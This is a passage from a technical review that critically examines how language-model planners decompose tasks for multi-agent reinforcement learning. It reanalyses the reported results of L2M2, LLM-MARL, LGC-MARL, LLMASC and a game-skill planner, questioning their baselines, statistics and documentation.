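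rᵢ = rᵢ(environment) + rᵢ(subgoal)

L2M2 is another system in which the language model picks a target and a shaped reward trains the agents to reach it. The paper does not give a formula for the subgoal reward.

### Results in open space

The simpler experiments use VMAS, a two-dimensional physics simulator. In its navigation task, four agents cross an open field to a shared goal.

The main baseline for L2M2 is HiSOMA, an earlier system from the same research group. *HiSOMA* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-level hierarchy with a self-organising neural network called FALCON at the top. FALCON learns which decisions lead to reward in which states. For the comparison with L2M2, a single FALCON controller was trained on four simplified simulations of the tasks and then directed one group of agents.

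Both planners can direct agents either while the agents learn or after QMIX has trained their policies without a planner. The table covers both cases.

| Method | Training steps | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX without a planner | 1 million | 95.63% |
| Trained QMIX policies, directed by HiSOMA | none added | 96.25% |
| Trained QMIX policies, directed by L2M2 | none added | 95.00% |
| QMIX learning under HiSOMA | 1 million | 84.38% |
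| QMIX learning under L2M2 | 200,000 | 94.79% |

Once the agents could navigate, neither planner made much difference. L2M2 helped the team learn faster, reaching about the same level as QMIX in a fifth of the steps. That fraction compares full training runs, so it overstates the speedup if QMIX came close to 95% well before the end of its million steps.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the language model. Nearby subgoals and a reward for reaching them would probably speed up learning however the subgoals were chosen. HiSOMA's low score shows that badly chosen subgoals can hurt, but in an open field a person could generate good ones with a few lines of code that space points evenly along a straight line to the target.

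In the second VMAS task, passage, five agents must reach a goal behind a barrier by getting through a single gap, whose position is random. L2M2 reached a win rate of 8.75% and QMIX reached 6.25% after 1.5 million steps. Both methods failed in more than nine games out of ten, and the difference between them is less than one extra win per 32-game evaluation. Geng and colleagues nevertheless present this result as a greater benefit on a harder task.

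The number of training steps is uncertain too. Geng and colleagues report L2M2's result "within 200k steps" but list a budget of 400,000 for this task. If L2M2 used all 400,000, it took 27% of QMIX's steps, which is above the 15–20% they claim overall.

Passage is probably also the task where agents are most likely to get in each other's way. A planner that sees the whole team could send the agents through the gap one at a time, but these results provide little evidence that L2M2 did this well.

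### Choosing among given waypoints

The harder experiments use MOSMAC, an extension of SMAC that the same group developed for long tasks. Four siege tanks have to cross a 128 × 128 map from the bottom left to a building at the top right. The version that Geng and colleagues chose has no enemies, but its terrain includes cliffs, ramps and dead ends.

MOSMAC normally supplies waypoints. *Benchmarking MARL on Long Horizon Sequential Multi-Objective Tasks* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2024) reports that the designers divided each of three routes into a series of targets, and that a complete task has six to eight subtasks. The tanks observe the direction and distance of their current target and earn a reward for getting closer to it. The designers have therefore decomposed the task and shaped the reward before any planner is involved.

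By default, a rule picks one of the three routes at random for each game. QMIX trained its policies under this rule, and HiSOMA and L2M2 then directed the same policies without changing them. The table gives means and standard deviations over five policies.

| Controller | Win rate | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Random route | 83.13 ± 10.96% | 9.45 ± 0.85 |
| HiSOMA | 94.38 ± 1.40% | 10.82 ± 0.13 |
| L2M2 | 98.75 ± 2.80% | 9.92 ± 0.21 |

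If each policy played 32 games, L2M2 lost 2 of 160 games, HiSOMA lost 9 and the random rule lost 27. L2M2's lead over HiSOMA is small but about three times its standard error, so it is probably real.

HiSOMA nevertheless had the higher return, by a margin much larger than the variation between policies. Geng and colleagues do not explain this. HiSOMA may have chosen routes with more waypoints and so collected more intermediate rewards. If so, return would be a poor measure of success and win rate a better one. But HiSOMA is still the better planner when judged by the reward the agents were trained on.

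The random rule is a very weak baseline. Suppose two of the routes always lead to a win. For the average to be 83.13%, the third would have to lead to a win in about 49% of games (3 × 83.13 − 200), and a rule that avoided it would win every time. Geng and colleagues say that difficult terrain often trapped the tanks under the random rule, which fits this explanation. But they did not report win rates for each route, so it is impossible to tell whether L2M2 planned well at each waypoint or just avoided one bad route.

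### Removing the waypoints

Geng and colleagues then removed the waypoints. This produced the most interesting result in the paper, because the planner had to break down the task itself by choosing intermediate positions.

| Method | Win rate | Return |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX without a planner | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 0.73 ± 0.09 |
| HiSOMA | 14.68 ± 14.14% | 7.65 ± 2.49 |
| L2M2 | 68.13 ± 25.14% | 9.39 ± 2.06 |

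The first and last rows differ in training as well as in the use of a language model, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of adding one. QMIX without a planner had to learn the task from scratch without waypoints, with a training budget of 20 million steps for MOSMAC's complex terrain. The policies under HiSOMA and L2M2 had already trained with waypoints on the same terrain and had learned to drive to a nearby target. The saving in training steps seen in VMAS therefore does not carry over to this result.

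Geng and colleagues planned to train agents under L2M2 on MOSMAC for 100,000 steps but report no result. All of L2M2's scores on this map come from policies trained under the random rule, so there is no evidence that the language model helped agents learn there.

The comparison with HiSOMA is fairer, since both planners directed policies with the same kind of pretraining. L2M2's lead of 53 percentage points is about four times its standard error. The standard deviation of 25 points in L2M2's results suggests that success still depended heavily on which policy carried out the plan. L2M2 may have won partly because its general-purpose model did not have to transfer from simplified simulations, as HiSOMA's controller did. Geng and colleagues mention problems with that transfer in the passage task.

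QMIX may not have been the strongest learner to use without a planner either. Geng and colleagues justify the choice by citing its good performance on MOSMAC. But Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2024) report in a conference poster on the benchmark that independent methods, in which each agent learns separately, did better than centralised training on both short and long tasks. Geng (2024) adds in *Scaling up Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* that this was especially true on complex terrain. All the methods had trouble with long tasks, so an independent learner could also have scored zero without waypoints, but it would have been a more convincing baseline.

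### Would a simple distance rule do as well?

L2M2's prompt already contains the distance that would remain after each available move. A greedy rule that chooses the available move with the smallest remaining distance could therefore replace the language model. In the example above, this rule sends the agent north-east. It needs no training and never chooses a blocked move, but Geng and colleagues did not test it.

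The L2M2 paper offers evidence that the language model plans. A map of the positions it chose shows that it mostly guided the tanks through the centre and away from cliffs and ramps, which the paper says experienced players would recognise as the best route. But the tanks start at the bottom left and the goal is at the top right, so a straight line to the goal also crosses the centre, and the greedy rule would head the same way wherever the obstacles allowed.

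The two methods would differ at a dead end. Suppose the agent enters a pocket in a cliff and can only get out by moving west. Every move that reduces the distance is blocked, so the greedy rule steps west as the least bad move, then goes straight back into the pocket on the next turn. A planner with some memory or knowledge of the map could continue west until it was clear. However, L2M2's prompt describes only the agents' current surroundings, and the model would have to infer the rest. If the greedy rule won far fewer than 68% of games, L2M2 would have shown an ability to plan around obstacles. If it won about as many, the language model would be doing no more than picking the smallest distance from a list, which the greedy rule does with much less computation.

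The hand-designed reward uses straight-line distance, which misleads an agent that has to move away from the goal to get around a cliff. A designer who knows the map could instead use the length of the shortest passable route, which decreases all the way along the detour, and reward the agents based on its discounted change. This would be potential-based shaping and would need no language model. L2M2's result shows that QMIX fails without waypoints or a planner, but not whether it would fail with a good reward.

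### The cost of a saved step

Geng and colleagues measure sample efficiency in environment steps, which leaves out the computation needed to call the language model. They acknowledge this overhead as a limitation. It also led them to avoid using algorithms such as MAPPO with the planner, because these need many parallel games and each game would need its own calls.

In VMAS navigation, L2M2 saved 800,000 environment steps. If it called the model once every eight steps, its 200,000 training steps required 25,000 calls. By this rough estimate, L2M2 saves time overall only if each call takes less time than 800,000 / 25,000 = 32 environment steps. An eight-billion-parameter model writing up to 150 tokens probably takes longer than 32 steps of a simple two-dimensional simulator. On physical robots, where each step takes real time and causes wear, saving steps could easily justify the calls.

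Geng (2026), in *Scaling Up Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Hierarchical Heterogeneous Modular Architectures*, nevertheless calls the smaller number of training samples "a significant computational reduction". The published results support the claim of fewer samples for one VMAS task, but they do not include the measurements of computing time needed to show that total computation fell.

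### LLM-MARL: learning when to ask

One way to reduce this overhead is to call the planner only when its advice is likely to help. LLM-MARL does this with a query gate, a small network that determines at each step whether to call the language model. Zhengyang Li (2025) presents the system in *Language-Guided Multi-Agent Learning in Simulations*. Another version, by Li, Campos and Wang (2025), is titled *Language-driven Coordination And Learning In Multi-agent Simulation Environments*.

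LLM-MARL uses GPT-3.5 in three roles. A coordinator assigns subgoals to the whole team, a communicator writes messages between agents, and a memory retrieves strategies that worked in similar situations. The coordinator is a central planner like L2M2's, but its subgoals are sentences instead of moves from a fixed list. In a football example, the task is to defend and counterattack. The coordinator assigns the player near the home goal to hold the defensive line, the one in midfield to support the left flank, and the one near the opponents' box to pressure the defenders.

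A learned encoder turns each subgoal into 128 numbers, which the agent's policy receives as an additional input. The policy then learns from two sources:

L = L_RL + λ L_subgoal

L_RL is the usual PPO objective, and λ sets the weight of the language model's guidance. L_subgoal penalises the policy for giving a low probability to the action the language model selects. This influences the agent more directly than a bonus for reaching a target, since it trains the agent to imitate a specific choice. But the coordinator in the example produces a sentence, while the football agents choose among moving in eight directions, passing and shooting. Li does not explain how "hold the defensive line" becomes one of these actions.

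The gate compares the benefit of a call with its price:

(reward with the model − reward without it) − α × cost of the call

Suppose each call carries a penalty of 0.05. If advice would raise the reward from 0.60 to 0.62, the net gain is −0.03 and the gate should learn to skip the call. If it would raise the reward from 0.40 to 0.70, the net gain is 0.25 and the call is worthwhile. Li reports that the gate removed 43% of unnecessary calls without reducing performance. Training the gate takes extra work because it requires knowing how the team would have done without the advice.

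With fewer calls, agents also act on older advice. Li found that during fast counterattacks, subgoals sometimes no longer fitted the situation and agents then hesitated. The gate would have to detect these moments immediately, because they are also when waiting for a reply does the most harm.

### Subgoals that help only alongside messages

Li compared LLM-MARL with MAPPO, QMIX and reduced versions of the system in three-a-side football, a grid battle with 40 agents per team, and a set of StarCraft II tasks. The table shows win rates in per cent.

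| Environment | LLM-MARL | Messages, no subgoals | Subgoals, no messages | Random roles, no messages | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 81.2 | 68.1 | 60.2 | 58.5 | 69.4 | 61.7 |
| Battle | 78.4 | 64.2 | 55.9 | 54.7 | 66.1 | 59.8 |
| StarCraft II | 83.6 | 72.0 | 69.1 | 66.3 | 74.4 | 68.7 |

The full system beat MAPPO by 9 to 12 percentage points and QMIX by 15 to 20. The reduced versions are more informative about decomposition, because one replaces the model's subgoals with randomly drawn roles such as attacker and defender. Without messages, the language model's subgoals beat these random roles by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Agents with subgoals but no messages also did 5 to 10 points worse than plain MAPPO in every case.

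With messages present, adding subgoals raised the win rate by 12 to 14 points. Li concludes that subgoals and messages contribute independently, but these results suggest that their effects depend on each other. An agent may need to know what its teammates are doing before its own subgoal is useful. If so, sending each agent a private subgoal, as L2M2 does, would not be enough in games that require close teamwork.

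Li also reports that when the language model was temporarily unavailable in football, both agents chased the ball, whereas with subgoals one stayed back to defend. This division of labour plausibly came from language, although Li does not report how often it occurred.

### Problems with LLM-MARL's documentation

These results deserve less confidence than L2M2's, because the description of the experiments contains several contradictions:

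- **Number of games.** Li says that the tests of the reduced versions used ten games with each of three seeds. In 30 football games, a win rate has to be a multiple of 3.3%, but the table lists 58.5%, 60.2% and 68.1%.
- **Effect of subgoals.** The text reports that removing them lowered the win rate by 8–13%. The table shows drops of 11.6 to 14.2 points.
- **Timing.** The text has the coordinator assign subgoals at every step, while the pseudocode does so once per episode. The value of a query gate depends on which is correct.
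- **Evaluation.** Li used stored answers to avoid calling the model during tests, but also reports an improvement of over 20% on unfamiliar maps. A store of old answers would not normally cover new situations, and Li does not say where the subgoals for those maps came from.

The paper also gives no standard deviations, so it is hard to tell whether a gap of one or two points between reduced versions is more than noise. Li introduces LLM-MARL as an alternative to frameworks that need hand-designed reward shaping or role assignments, but none of the baselines uses a hand-designed subgoal reward or a sensible fixed set of roles. A football team with one permanent defender and two attackers would have been an easy baseline to add.

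## LGC-MARL and LLMASC: one central plan or a vote among agents

LLM-MARL's subgoals helped much more when the agents also exchanged messages. LGC-MARL and LLMASC coordinate agents in other ways. In LGC-MARL (LLM-based Graph Collaboration MARL), a central planner decides whose action depends on whose, and each agent finds out what the agents it depends on will do before it acts. In LLMASC, each agent consults its own language model, and the team votes on a shared plan.

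### The planner and its critic

*Enhancing Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LGC-MARL, designed for teams of household robots. GPT-4 turns an instruction into a list of subtasks, and a second instance of GPT-4, the critic, checks the list for mistakes.

In the paper's example, the task is to microwave a plate with an egg on it. The first plan has seven steps: go to the plate, pick it up, go to the egg, put the egg on the plate, go to the microwave, put the plate in, and switch the microwave on. The critic flags that the microwave door is closed, so the robot can't put the plate inside. The planner then adds a step to open the door and another to close it before switching the microwave on.

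The corrected plan still has no step for picking up the egg, and the robot is already carrying the plate when it reaches the egg. The plan fails at step four unless the command for putting the egg on the plate also picks up the egg.

The critic reviews a plan before any robot moves, whereas SAMA replans only after an agent has failed, and L2M2 checks only the format of a reply and whether each move is available. But an early review helps only if GPT-4 can recognise the kinds of error it makes, and the evidence on this is mixed. According to *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), Stechly and colleagues found in 2025 that a model's criticism of its own plans can make them worse, and that the gains came from a sound external verifier. However, *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) reports that a separate judge model can find most errors through plain-language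 criticism alone.

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) has the model check whether each action's preconditions hold in the current state. The open door is one such precondition. A person could also write the preconditions in a formal notation such as STRIPS and have a program check them, but Jia and colleagues did not compare their critic with such a program.

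### From a graph to a matrix

The planner also generates a directed graph of the dependencies between agents. The microwave example has only one robot, so suppose three share the job. Robot 1 operates the door, robot 2 carries the plate and robot 3 works the switch. Robot 2's action depends on robot 1's, and robot 3's depends on robot 2's, which gives the graph 1 → 2 → 3.

A program converts the graph into an adjacency matrix M. In the convention that Song and Li (2026), in *UAM-MARL*, use for a later system of the same type, a 1 in row j and column i means that agent i depends on agent j:

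| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Robot 2** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Robot 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column lists one robot's predecessors, or parents. Column 1 is empty, so robot 1 chooses first. Every robot i then follows a learned policy

πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ, a_parents(i))

where oᵢ is its own observation and a_parents(i) are the actions its parents have just chosen.

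All this happens within a single time step. The list of subtasks puts opening the door before inserting the plate, though the two may be many steps apart. The graph signals to robot 2 that robot 1 is about to close the door in the current step. QMIX can get such situations wrong. In Devlin and Kudenko's matching game, for instance, a second agent that received the first agent's choice could match it every time.

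The order exists only if the graph has no cycles. This type of policy comes from Ruan, Du and colleagues (2022), in *GCS*, where a network learns the graph from experience. Their training penalises cycles through the quantity

g(M) = trace(e^M) − n

for n agents and a matrix of zeros and ones. The diagonal of Mᵏ counts the routes of k arrows that return to their starting point, and e^M adds up all the powers of M with weights 1/k!. The chain above has no such routes, so g = 0. An arrow from robot 3 back to robot 1 would create routes of length 3, 6 and so on, and g would rise to 3(1/3! + 1/6! + …), or about 0.50. Ruan and colleagues also limit the length of the longest chain, because each extra link makes the last agent wait longer. Jia and colleagues ask GPT-4 for a graph without cycles but do not describe a check that it has none.

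GPT-4 also writes the reward function. The example in the paper penalises collisions, gives a large reward for completing a subtask, and also rewards every agent when any of them completes one. This shared reward is like sharing Overcooked's bonuses between both cooks. Jia and colleagues train the policies over a set of tasks so that they adapt faster to new ones, a technique called meta-learning.

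### Results in simulated homes

The experiments used AI2-THOR, a 3D simulator of household rooms, with four scenes, four agents and more than 100 runs per scene. A run failed if agents collided, got in each other's way or ran out of time.

Jia and colleagues compared LGC-MARL with two systems that use GPT-4 without reinforcement learning. In one, a central model plans every agent's actions. In the other, each agent has its own model and the agents coordinate by dialogue. The table gives the success rate, the average completion time in seconds and the relative token use, where 1 is the lowest for any version in any scene.

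| Scene | Central model | Models in dialogue | LGC-MARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 / 100 s / 6.3 | 0.68 / 155 s / 10.7 | 0.92 / 66 s / 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.54 / 108 s / 7.8 | 0.61 / 189 s / 14.2 | 0.88 / 79 s / 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.57 / 105 s / 7.5 | 0.64 / 182 s / 13.6 | 0.90 / 76 s / 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.51 / 116 s / 8.8 | 0.60 / 206 s / 16.3 | 0.87 / 85 s / 3.5 |

LGC-MARL succeeded far more often than dialogue, finished in less than half the time, and used about a fifth of the tokens. These results support letting trained policies handle the movements, but they provide little evidence about decomposition, since the central model also divides up the task.

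LGC-MARL also reached a higher reward than the MARL algorithms QMIX, MAPPO and GCS, but Jia and colleagues split the tasks into subtasks for those algorithms beforehand. The result therefore tests the graph policy and doesn't show whether the decomposition helps. GCS is the most informative comparison because it uses the same kind of policy with a learned graph, though meta-learning may account for part of the difference in reward.

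### What each part contributes

Jia and colleagues then removed one component at a time. The table shows success rates.

| Scene | Full system | No model-written reward | No critic | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Removing the graph caused the largest drop, 0.19 to 0.22, and left the system only about 0.05 ahead of the models in dialogue. It also added 9 to 12 seconds per task. In this version the language model communicates with the agents directly, so the drop may partly reflect a less effective way of delivering the plan.

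The critic added 0.16 to 0.18, which is strong evidence that reviewing plans helped in these homes, despite the general limits of self-criticism. It hardly affected completion time, and in two scenes the system used fewer tokens with the critic than without it.

The model-written reward added only 0.03 to 0.07. With 100 runs, a gap of that size in one scene could easily be chance, but the gap has the same sign in all four scenes, so there is probably a small effect. Its meaning depends on the replacement reward, which Jia and colleagues describe only as "imperfect". If a person designed that reward, then a hand-made reward did nearly as well as GPT-4's once the task had been divided. If it rewarded only finishing the whole task, then the subtasks and the graph made shaping almost unnecessary. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, so it leaves open whether language can replace shaping.

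### Does the graph have to come from a language model?

Jia and colleagues did not test a hand-drawn graph, but Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna (2026) ran a related comparison in *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?*, using four games from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment. At the start of each episode, a small language model reads a description of every agent's observation and returns a matrix of weights between 0 and 1. The weights control how much each agent's network draws on its teammates' observations, and QMIX trains the whole system. One of the methods they compared it with, DCG, uses a fixed graph.

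The language model's graph had the best average return in three games, but its lead was clear in only one. In Adversary, where a team has to reach a landmark despite an opponent, it scored 62.9, compared with 38.8 for the fixed graph. In a pushing task, their scores were close, at −8.3 and −8.6. In Reference, where each of two agents knows only the other's destination, the language model's graph scored −34.4, worse than both the fixed graph (−28.2) and plain QMIX (−29.9).

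Even the win in Adversary may depend little on how the language model chooses the graph. Five language models all scored between 59.6 and 62.9 there, including one with half a billion parameters. In the pushing task, the team did worse with that model's graphs than with any baseline. If the same model does as well as the others in Adversary, the benefit may come simply from sharing observations, whatever the weights. A matrix with equal weights would have tested that.

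### LLMASC: agreeing on a mode

Yu, Liu and colleagues designed LLMASC (*Many Minds, One Path*, 2026) for teams that have to keep a system stable over a long period. They tested it on a group of two-legged walkers carrying a load over rough ground, a city's traffic lights, and the controllers that keep a power grid's voltage within limits.

A template turns each agent's observation and recent history into a short text. The agent's own copy of GPT-4o takes this text and outputs its reasoning and a proposed mode, such as "maintain", "adjust" or "switch to mode k". The proposal with the most votes becomes the team's plan, and fixed priorities break ties. Each agent then selects one of several learned controllers based on the plan and its own observation.

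Suppose the walker in front detects a ledge and proposes a careful mode, while the two behind it detect flat ground and propose keeping the current one. The careful mode loses two votes to one, although the only walker with the relevant information voted for it. A central planner that received all three observations would have the information about the ledge. Yu and colleagues also describe a version that blends the proposals in proportion to each model's stated confidence. With confidences of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the front walker's proposal would have a weight of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. This works only if each model's stated confidence reflects how much relevant information it has.

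The majority vote also gives every agent the same mode, so it does not divide the work, and any specialisation has to come from the learned controllers. LLMASC therefore tests agreement on a strategy in language more than task decomposition.

### Results under a vote

The learned baselines were MAPPO and two related algorithms, HAPPO and HASAC. Yu and colleagues also handwrote a set of rules for each environment. The table shows the percentage of 100 test episodes in which the system stayed within its safety limits throughout, such as a load tilt of less than 5°.

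| Environment | MAPPO | Hand-written rules | LLMASC | LLMASC with raw observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkers | 54 | 56 | 78 | 36 |
| Traffic lights | 83 | 82 | 93 | 74 |
| Power grid | 64 | 56 | 75 | 44 |

LLMASC did best in all three. The paper's headline gain of 44% for the walkers is relative to MAPPO. The hand-written rules did slightly better than MAPPO there, and LLMASC beat those rules by 22 percentage points, a relative gain of 39%.

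These rules replaced the whole controller, so the comparison does not show whether a person could have chosen the modes equally well for the same learned controllers. The training objective also subtracts an instability penalty that a person defines for each environment. If the baselines trained without this penalty, some of LLMASC's lead comes from a hand-designed reward.

The last column gives the results when the language models received raw numbers instead of text. LLMASC then did worse than MAPPO in every case. (Yu and colleagues write that the stability rate fell by 36% to 74%, but it fell to those levels, a drop of 19 to 42 percentage points.) Voting by poorly informed models evidently gives worse results than not voting, and the hand-made template is as important here as the state interpretation function was in YOLO-MARL.

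With the template in place, the choice of model mattered little for the walkers. The tiny Qwen3-0.6B kept them stable in 70% of episodes, compared with 72% for the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and 78% for GPT-4o. If such a small model can make the decision this well, a short list of rules may be enough. In the power grid, the eight alternative models scored between 62% and 67%, about the same as MAPPO without a language model, so the advantage there depended on GPT-4o.

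Replacing MAPPO with other learners helps check the system as a whole. HAPPO kept the walkers stable in 23% of episodes on its own and in 60% as part of LLMASC. For traffic lights, the figures were 78% and 79%, and HAPPO's long-term success rate fell from 88% to 84% with LLMASC. The walkers may benefit more because one agent out of step can tip the load.

None of these experiments removes the vote. Letting each agent follow its own proposal would show whether agreement matters, and giving all the descriptions to one model would compare a vote with a central plan. Repeated votes could also make a team switch back and forth. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example in which the majority answer among language models changes as they refine their reasoning.

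### Communication, information and model calls

The two designs place different demands on a team during play:

| | LGC-MARL | LLMASC |
|---|---|---|
| Information for the language model | The whole team's observations | One agent's observation per model |
| Messages | Plans from the planner, and each agent's action to those that depend on it | Every agent's proposal |
| Model calls | A plan and its review, a reward function, and new graphs | One per agent for every vote |

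During training, LLMASC uses a central critic network that estimates the value of each plan from the full state. Once trained, it needs only the agents' proposals, so it suits traffic lights or power stations that can't send all their data to one place.

It is unclear how often LGC-MARL calls GPT-4. Its pseudocode requests a new graph at every time step, which is hard to reconcile with its low token use. Yu and colleagues measured about 1.6 seconds per response from GPT-4o. At that speed, generating about 40 graphs would fill a 66-second household task, so either the tasks took very few time steps or LGC-MARL reused its graphs.

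The same delay limits LLMASC. The delay is negligible for traffic lights, which change every 180 seconds, and tolerable for the grid, which has 5-second steps. But a walker takes a step every 0.1 seconds, so a vote arrives about 16 steps late. Yu and colleagues point out that the walkers' sensors cover the next 25 steps of terrain, which leaves enough time to prepare for a ledge, but the vote still comes too late for the walkers to react when a teammate stumbles.

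A vote takes more resources in a larger team, and it may also be less well informed. With two walkers, the one that detects a ledge can at least force a tie, but with nine it could lose eight to one. LLMASC's stability rate fell from 90% with two walkers to 72% with nine, though this may be because a load on nine walkers is harder to keep level.

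## Language models that choose skills and tactics during a game

In LLMASC, the vote gives every agent the same mode. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026), from the games company Electronic Arts, instead uses one language model to choose a separate skill for each agent about twice a second. This central planner assigns behaviours such as fighting or defending, whereas *L2M2* assigns navigation subgoals.

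The study compares the planner with a hand-designed behaviour tree, a kind of comparison that most of the earlier systems lacked. Behaviour trees are a common way to control computer opponents in games. A program checks hand-written conditions in a fixed order until one of them selects a behaviour.

### Choosing skills for two agents

Two teams of two agents fight over a zone in an arena. The first team to spend a total of eight seconds in the zone wins. If an agent dies, it returns to the game but its team loses half its progress. A game without a winner after 60 seconds is a draw.

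Each agent can use one of four skills:

1. Navigate moves it towards the zone.
2. Combat attacks visible enemies.
3. Secure defends the zone from inside.
4. Retreat takes it to a health pickup.

The planner is Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model. The fixed part of its prompt contains the rules of the game, instructions on when to use each skill, and advice on teamwork. This advice includes having one agent secure the zone while the other guards the area with Combat, since one agent is enough to hold the zone.

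The rest of the prompt describes the current state, mostly in coarse labels. Health is HIGH above 66%, MEDIUM above 33% and LOW otherwise, and distances are NEAR, MID or FAR. In Hösch and colleagues' example, Agent 1 is securing the zone with full health, and Agent 2 is fighting just outside it with 53% health, which counts as MEDIUM. Both have an enemy nearby.

The model must reply with two numbers and no reasoning. The answer here, following the prompt's advice, is "3,2", which leaves both agents as they are. The behaviour tree makes the same choice. For each agent, it checks whether health is low, then whether the agent is in or near the zone, then whether enemies are visible. If none of these apply, it selects Navigate. The agents also share a record of their roles, so Agent 2 fights while Agent 1 secures the zone.

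The prompt therefore contains most of the tree's rules in English. A person still wrote down when to use each skill and how to divide the roles, although Hösch and colleagues say their system avoids "manual rule engineering". They did not test a prompt without this advice.

Each skill is a small network that chooses movements and shots 12.5 times a second, or about six times per planner decision. This lets an agent aim and dodge without waiting for the language model.

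### A hand-shaped reward for every skill

Hösch and colleagues trained each skill separately for 10 million steps with PPO, in practice scenes with simple scripted opponents. Each skill had its own hand-shaped reward:

- Navigate earns reward for getting closer to the zone.
- Combat earns 3 points per kill, with smaller amounts for damage and for facing an enemy.
- Secure earns the same combat rewards and a bonus for every step in the zone.
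- Retreat earns 10 points for collecting a health pickup.

The system thus depends on reward shaping for all its low-level behaviour. A person also decided which four skills the game needs, so the language model only chooses among them and does not divide the task itself.

The other baseline is a single policy that learns the whole game without separate skills. It trained for 30 million steps, half of them against copies of itself and half against a simple scripted team. Its hand-designed reward combines terms for fighting, survival, holding the zone and winning.

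### The best fighters lost

The table shows the results of 1,000 games per pairing.

| Pairing | First team won | Second team won | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner against single policy | 67.0% | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Behaviour tree against single policy | 72.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% |
| Planner against behaviour tree | 46.4% | 51.5% | 2.1% |

The single policy's agents were the best at fighting, with 2.07 kills per death, compared with 0.90 for the planner's agents and 0.41 for the tree's. But a team wins by spending time in the zone, and people who played against the single policy noticed that its agents shot from a distance and rarely entered it.

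Its reward probably encouraged this. A kill earned 3 points, each point of damage 0.05, and each step in the zone 0.02. A typical agent earned 12 points per game from dealing 240 damage, more than the 10 for winning. Discounting made the win count for even less. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 12.5 decisions per second, a win 20 seconds away was worth about 0.8 points.

This resembles the robot footballer that kept touching the ball instead of scoring. Hösch and colleagues take the single policy's defeat as a sign that coordination matters, but they did not try a larger reward for holding the zone, which might have closed much of the gap.

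### Is the planner as good as the tree?

Hösch and colleagues call the planner "statistically equivalent" to the behaviour tree because the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.103), but a non-significant difference does not prove that the two are equivalent.

The tree won 515 of the 979 games that had a winner, or 52.6%. Given the margin of error, its true share could plausibly be anywhere from 49.5% to 55.7%, so the two may be equally good or the tree may have a modest lead.

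To establish equivalence, researchers choose in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual check uses a 90% confidence interval, which here runs from 50.0% to 55.2%. The planner would narrowly fail this test even if a result 5 points above an even split counted as unimportant.

The tree also did better against the single policy, winning 5.2 percentage points more of its games than the planner did, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. Part of this gap arises because the planner drew more games. Among games with a winner, the gap is 3.4 points, or about 1.8 standard errors. Together, the two comparisons suggest that the tree is slightly better.

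### Separating the skills from the planner

According to Hösch and colleagues, the tree and the planner use the same four skills. If so, most of the improvement over the single policy comes from having these skills and a sensible way to choose among them. The tree and the planner each beat the single policy by about 50 points, while only 5 points separated them when they played each other. The improvement did not require a language model, since the tree, a short list of rules, did at least as well.

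However, the tree may not have run the same trained networks. The paper also describes it as having "rule-based controls", and its agents hit with 96% of their shots, compared with 32% for the planner's agents. The same Combat network would probably not aim so differently when selected by a different program. If the tree had its own controls, the planner might have chosen skills better and still lost because its agents shot less accurately. Running both on identical networks would show which chooses skills better, and testing a version that picks skills at random would show how much the choice matters.

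Hösch and colleagues suggest several reasons why the planner did not beat the tree. The planner has no measure of how well a skill is going, and it sometimes switches too early. A switch can also put a skill in a situation that did not occur in its training. Training the planner together with its skills could avoid this last problem, but would require much more experience.

A language model can write a behaviour tree, which weakens the strongest practical argument for the planner, that someone would otherwise have to write the tree by hand. In *LLM-SMAC* (Deng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a decision tree as a Python script, tests it in StarCraft battles and revises it based on the results. The scripts won 90% to 100% of games on 19 of 23 SMAC maps, though Deng and colleagues played only ten games per script. On the other four maps, the system never produced a winning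 script. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, QMIX with the built-in dense reward won most of its games on three of those four maps, so written rules did not fully replace learned control.

*Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (2025) describes a similar use of language models to generate behaviour trees for commercial games, which need fast decisions. A tree written in advance needs no language model during play, whereas Gemma has to run about 120 times in a one-minute game.

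### Games against people

The planner did better than the tree against human opponents. Teams drawn from 15 participants played 90 games against each system. The planner's team won 23 games (25.6%), the tree's won 12 (13.3%) and the single policy's won 1 (1.1%). A gap as large as the one between the planner and the tree would arise by chance about one time in 25 if the games were independent, but each person played several games, so the evidence is weaker than that.

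People may have learned to predict what the tree's agents would do. Some participants noticed that these agents stood still in the zone and always went for a health pickup at the same health level. The planner's agents switched between skills in more varied ways, and one participant chose them as the most human-like because they seemed to adapt.

Nine participants chose the planner's team as the most human-like, five chose the single policy's team, and one chose the tree's. Hösch and colleagues report p = 0.027 for this result, but those counts give about 0.04. The planner's average human-likeness rating was only 2.8 out of 5, just below neutral.

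The skills contributed to the impression the planner's team made. Four of the eight printed explanations for choosing that team mention jumping, which the skill networks control. If the tree's agents had different controls, people may have been responding as much to how the agents moved as to how the language model directed them.

### One tactic for a whole squad

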